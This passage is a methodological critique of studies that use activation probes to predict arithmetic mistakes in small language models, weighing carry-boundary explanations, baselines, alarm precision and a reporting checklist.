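Guessing would score about 50% in each of these tests:

| Test | Accuracy of the best detectors |
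|---|---|
| Three-digit sums | 95.4% |
| Addition steps in word problems, after training on such steps | 80–90% |
| The same steps, after training only on bare sums | About 85% |
| Steps written in free prose, after training on bare sums of up to five digits | 72% |

The 95.4% is 229 of 240 sums, with an interval of 92% to 97%. It is the highest value among five detectors at 26 layers, and the study describes no separate data for choosing between them, so accuracy on new sums would probably be slightly lower. The result doesn't depend much on the prompt, since the best detectors reached 94.6% with no worked examples and 95.8% with one. Detectors for another small model, Phi-3, also exceeded 90%, and accuracy was similar on a mixture of addition and subtraction.

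For the word problems, Sun and colleagues took one equation from each of the model's responses. They took the first equation if every equation was right, and otherwise the first wrong one, which could come from any step. Later steps tend to involve larger numbers because they usually add a new number to a running total. A probe trained on this set could therefore have learned to predict the position of the step or the size of its numbers.

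The probes trained on bare sums could not have learned that shortcut, so the 85% is more convincing than the result in the row above it. Their scores could still happen to rise with larger numbers, though. Comparing right and wrong equations from the same step, with the same number of digits, would show whether number size explains the result.

### Whether the probe does the addition itself

The probes for the correct digit were more than 90% accurate on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong. The model may have computed the right answer but failed to output it. Alternatively, the activation may contain the two operands, and the probe may have learned to add them.

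Sun and colleagues tested the second explanation, that the probe itself adds the operands, at layer 5. If it did, it should have been able to find the total wherever the operands were available. Small neural networks could recover each operand digit at that layer with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct first digit of the total became readable only in much later layers.

This is decent evidence that the probe doesn't do the whole sum itself. It would be stronger if the operands had been easier to recover together. If mistakes on the six digits are independent, a probe at layer 5 would get all six right only about 78% of the time (the product of the six accuracies). Also, 560 examples may be enough to learn addition from one layer's format but too few to learn it from another's. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

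A direct test would be to train the same kind of small network on the six operand digits alone, using the same 560 sums, to predict which answers the language model got wrong. If this network does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing that the operands don't already supply. The layer-5 check can't rule this out, because predicting which sums will fail may be much easier than adding.

### Sums close to a carry

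A language model writes the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the columns to its right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. That is enough for the hundreds digit unless the tens digits add up to 9. In 147 + 255 they do, and the answer starts with 4 instead of 3 only because the ones produce a carry.

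Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were tested on five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. Both models did poorly on the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, one with a carry from the ones and one without. They did well on the other three sets, including sums with an ordinary carry from the tens.

The paper also reports that its rule predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, close to the observed 94.6% to 98.0%. The match is weaker than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, one pair in ten adds up to 9, so guessing with even odds on those sums would give 95% accuracy. Three of the four observed figures are higher, so the models probably do better than chance on those sums. Where the errors occur doesn't depend on this calculation.

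The sum 327 + 471 is also in the risky group, because its tens digits add up to 9. Difficulty seemed an unlikely explanation at first because the sum needs no carry, but on this account it is one of the hard sums.

The same idea could explain the probe's results. Suppose that all of Gemma 2 2B's errors fall on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. There are 32,400 of these among the 320,400 possible sums, and the model would get about 29,000 of them right, which is 9% of all its right answers. Now take a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and predict an error whenever the tens digits add up to 9. This rule catches every error and misjudges 9% of the right answers, so its accuracy is

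$$\frac{100\% + 91\%}{2} \approx 95\%$$

That figure matches the best probe's, and the rule needs no access to the model. The true figure may be lower, because Sun and colleagues don't report how many errors fall on such sums, though they already have the answers needed to check. If only 80% of errors did, the rule would reach about 85%.

The same assumption weakens the evidence that the model holds the right answer internally. In a balanced set, the model would have answered about eleven out of twelve sums whose tens digits add up to 9 incorrectly. Suppose the activation shows that the model is about to write 3 for 147 + 255, and that the answer must start with 3 or 4. A probe that picks the other digit, 4, will usually be right, even if nothing in the model represents the correct total. To rule this out, a researcher would use only these risky sums, half answered correctly and half incorrectly,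 so that picking the other digit would be right half the time.

### Carry potential

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, give a more graded version of the carry explanation. They define the carry potential Φ of a column as the amount flowing into it from the right, before rounding down to a whole carry. For the hundreds column of a three-digit sum, it is a tenth of the tens total plus a hundredth of the ones total:

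| Sum | Carry potential | Actual carry | Distance from a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 327 + 471 | 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 147 + 255 | 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 687 + 575 | 1.5 + 0.12 = 1.62 | 1 | 0.38 |

In their model, the network estimates Φ with some random noise of standard deviation σ and rounds the estimate down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

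$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With σ = 0.05, the first two sums in the table would each go wrong about a third of the time, and the last almost never, although it has a carry in both columns.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers by Qwen3-4B. Errors were common when Φ was near a whole number and rare in between, and the formula fitted the error rates well ($R^2$ = 0.80). At the digit they studied most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one. They also tried to correct the model's answers by combining a probe for the column's own total with a probe for the incoming carry. Replacing the carry probe with the true carry raised accuracy on single digits to 96.0%, while replacing the column probe with the true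 column total raised it to only 90.5%. This suggests that the carry is the main source of error.

A probe for correctness reached 82.4% accuracy on a balanced set. Wen and colleagues interpret it as detecting closeness to a boundary and argue that the activations contain no sharp error flag. Their plots support this, since wrong answers lie between the clusters of right ones. But they did not compare the probe with Φ alone, which anyone can calculate from the operands. The result also comes from a middle digit. Sun and colleagues' probe predicts the first digit, for which Wen and colleagues found a different error pattern.

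The carry problem also affects much larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. It counted a close carry error when a model carried from a column summing to 9 or failed to carry from one summing to 10. These errors and misaligned operands together explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

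About a fifth of columns pose this risk. If a model fails on each independently with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ such columns right with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 0.02, that is 90% with five risky columns and 74% with fifteen. Bie and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with where the first carry error occurred and found that they often matched closely, though several models made fewer mistakes than predicted in the last risky column. The formula would make a good operands-only baseline for a detector tested on long sums.

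### Comparing sums with the same columns

Difficulty is harder to rule out here than in a long reasoning trace. The prompt and the operands determine every token up to the equals sign, so they also determine the activation there. The probe's score, like any score based only on the question, is therefore the same for every answer to 147 + 255, and collecting more answers per sum can't help. The probe can only distinguish between sums, so comparing its performance with that of a simple rule is a useful test.

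Sums with the same column totals are the closest substitute for repeated attempts at the same problem. For example, 147 + 255, 157 + 245 and 145 + 257 all equal 402, and in each the hundreds add up to 3, the tens to 9 and the ones to 12. There are 140 sums with these column totals. They all have a carry potential of 1.02, so neither the rule about 9 nor Φ can distinguish them. If the model gets some right and others wrong, a probe that ranks the wrong ones higher must be using something beyond closeness to a carry. If the probe does no better than chance, that would justify the label "carry-boundary detector".

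The detector may also be tracking the model's uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues have no baseline for this. At the equals sign, the model assigns a probability to each possible next digit. For 147 + 255, it might give 3 a probability of 0.52 and 4 a probability of 0.45, and that near tie predicts an error without any probe. The baseline should include the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is easy to record. Confident wrong answers again need separate analysis.

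### Detectors that see the finished answer

To catch a mistake after the model has written it, researchers might use the activation at the last digit of 788. The carry explanation matters less there, because they can follow the same operands with both correct and incorrect totals. The main rival explanation is the validation gap that Bertolazzi and colleagues found between computing a sum and checking one.

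When the same wrong number appeared in both the working and the answer, the four models judged only 3% to 41% of the prompt pairs correctly. This is likely because of when the check happens. It takes place in the middle layers, but in most of the models a probe could recover the correct total only in higher layers, after the check was over.

An intervention supports this. The team took the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81 points without markedly lowering its accuracy on errors that appeared only in the working. Their experiment on the digit-comparing heads is a little harder to interpret, because they also multiplied the inserted attention patterns by more than three, which may have pushed the heads beyond their normal range.

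The validation gap can't explain Sun and colleagues' results, because at the equals sign there is not yet an answer to compare. It is a serious alternative explanation for a feature found in the middle layers from prompts in which the working and the answer disagree. The earlier coherence test, which repeats a false total, would show whether such a feature detects errors or mismatches. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only single-digit operands, so we don't know how far the gap extends to longer sums or larger models.

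### How much each wording claims

The evidence for Sun and colleagues' probe is good enough for some descriptions and not for others. From the most modest to the most ambitious:

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| "Predicts wrong first digits in this model's additions" | Accuracy on sums not used for training | About 95% on a balanced set |
| "Predicts wrong steps in addition word problems" | The same, with step number and operand length matched | About 85%, without the matching |
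| "Predicts errors beyond what the operands show" | A gain over carry rules and next-digit probabilities, or success among sums with equal columns | None |
| "Shows that the model has the right answer but writes a wrong one" | Recovery of the correct digit when right and wrong answers are balanced among the risky sums | Recovery above 90%, without that balance |
| "Predicts arithmetic errors" | Multiplication, division, fractions and ordinary prose, with results for each | Addition and subtraction, two small models, and 72% in prose |
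| "Detects arithmetic errors" | A response to false results already on the page, from paired edits and from the model's own mistakes | None, since the probe uses an earlier activation |

The row about operands is crucial because, without that evidence, even a probe that works for every operation might only identify problems that are hard for the model. The last row also needs a measurement taken after the mistake, because "detects" suggests that the mistake caused the score.

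A fair summary for an abstract would be: "A small probe on late-layer activations at the equals sign predicts whether Gemma 2 2B will write a wrong first digit in three-digit addition. Its accuracy is about 95% when right and wrong answers are equally common. We have not compared it with a predictor that uses only the operands." This is less exciting than "language models know when they are wrong", but it tells readers what the probe can do.

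A claim about the model itself, such as "the model notices that its sum is wrong", would also require evidence that the model uses the signal.

### How many alarms are right

Sun and colleagues' test set was half errors, but real work contains far fewer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong steps (its sensitivity), leaves 90% of correct steps alone (its specificity), and monitors a model that gets 2% of steps wrong. Of 1,000 steps, 20 are wrong and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct steps. Only 18 of its 116 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and error rate $\pi$,

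$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector gives very different results at the error rates in Sun and colleagues' data:

| Where the steps come from | Steps that are wrong | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced test set | 50% | 90% |
| Gemma's correctly formatted steps in word problems | 5.9% | 36% |
| Gemma's bare three-digit sums | 1.04% | 8.6% |

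Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of alarms to be right depends on the use, as Kane's approach to validity would suggest. The detector saves a reviewer a lot of work. Checking the 116 flagged steps instead of all 1,000 finds 18 of the 20 errors, and about one check in six finds a mistake instead of one in fifty. False alarms are a bigger problem for a program that interrupts the model at every alarm. If they are independent, the program would interrupt a trace of ten correct steps at least once 65% of the time. For half of the alarms to be right at a 2% error rate, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%.

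Sun and colleagues tested the detector on their 685 word-problem steps by interrupting the model after each alarm, telling it that the step looked wrong, and having it redo the sum. Roughly half of the steps contained errors. The detector raised 178 correct alarms and 22 false ones, so 89% of its alarms were right. Sun and colleagues don't report how many errors it missed, but if exactly half of the steps were wrong, it caught 52% of the errors and flagged 6% of the correct steps. At those rates, only about a third of its alarms would be right if errors occurred at their natural rate of 5.9%.

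The best two prompts corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%). That would be about 6% of all the wrong steps, including those the detector missed. Under most prompts, none of the 22 correct steps changed. This is reassuring, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 15%. Redoing every step without the detector would have been a useful comparison. If correct steps rarely change when redone, the detector may be more useful for saving time than for preventing damage.

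The method worked less well when Wen and colleagues adapted it to long additions, where the model had to redo one digit in the middle of a number. Accuracy on single digits fell from 86.3% to 79.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.9% to 71.4% for Gemma-3-4B. The drop for Qwen is puzzling because the paper also reports that 99.98% of that model's correct digits stayed the same. Whatever the explanation, a detector can be accurate even when the correction that follows it doesn't help.

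### A reporting checklist

Many of these doubts would be easier to resolve if researchers chose their tests before seeing the results. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the claimed mechanism and sets the pass mark before generating the test data. The researcher then intervenes at several strengths, with controls. Finally, the researcher freezes every adjustable choice and tests whether the claim holds in a new setting.

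Bugaud applied this procedure to a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their pre-set thresholds. The rejections support the procedure better than the AUROC does, because when most hypotheses fail, there is some reason to trust those that pass. Bugaud's claims are about populations of networks, so a detector in one language model has to be tested on new sums instead of new networks.

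A researcher testing Sun and colleagues' probe might commit to this plan: "We will collect 300 wrong and 300 right answers to new sums whose tens digits add up to 9. If the AUROC is below 0.70, we will call the probe a carry-boundary detector." With that many sums, an uninformative score would give an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, so the outcome would be clear.

The checklist below covers one detector. The right-hand column fills it in for this study.

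| What to report | Sun and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|
| The exact error, model, layer and token position | Wrong first digit of a sum, Gemma 2 2B, late layers, equals sign |
| Whether the score comes before or after the error | Before |
| The intended use, and how common errors are there | Redoing wrong steps; 5.9% of correctly formatted steps are wrong |
| Who or what labelled the errors | Exact arithmetic; for free prose, a language model first extracted the numbers, with 20 examples checked by hand |
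| How examples were chosen and split, with the number of errors in the test | 800 balanced sums, split 70/30, about 120 test errors |
| How many features, layers and probes were tried, and on which data the best was chosen | Five detectors at 26 layers; no separate selection data described |
| Baselines from length, position, wording, the question alone and the model's uncertainty | Majority guess only |
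| A comparison with difficulty held fixed | None; sums with equal columns would provide one |
| Scores on harmless edits, odd-looking true results and repeated false ones | Not applicable before the answer exists |
| Stability under new prompts and retraining | 94.6% to 95.8% with three prompts; no repeated training runs reported |
| Results for each error type and format, including the poor ones | Subtraction similar to addition; 72% in free prose |
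| For claims about what the model uses: an intervention, its controls and its assumptions | None; redoing a step changes the text, not the feature |
| Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alarms that are right at the real error rate | 178 correct and 22 false alarms on a roughly balanced set; missed errors not given |
| Tests and pass marks fixed in advance, with every failure | None reported |
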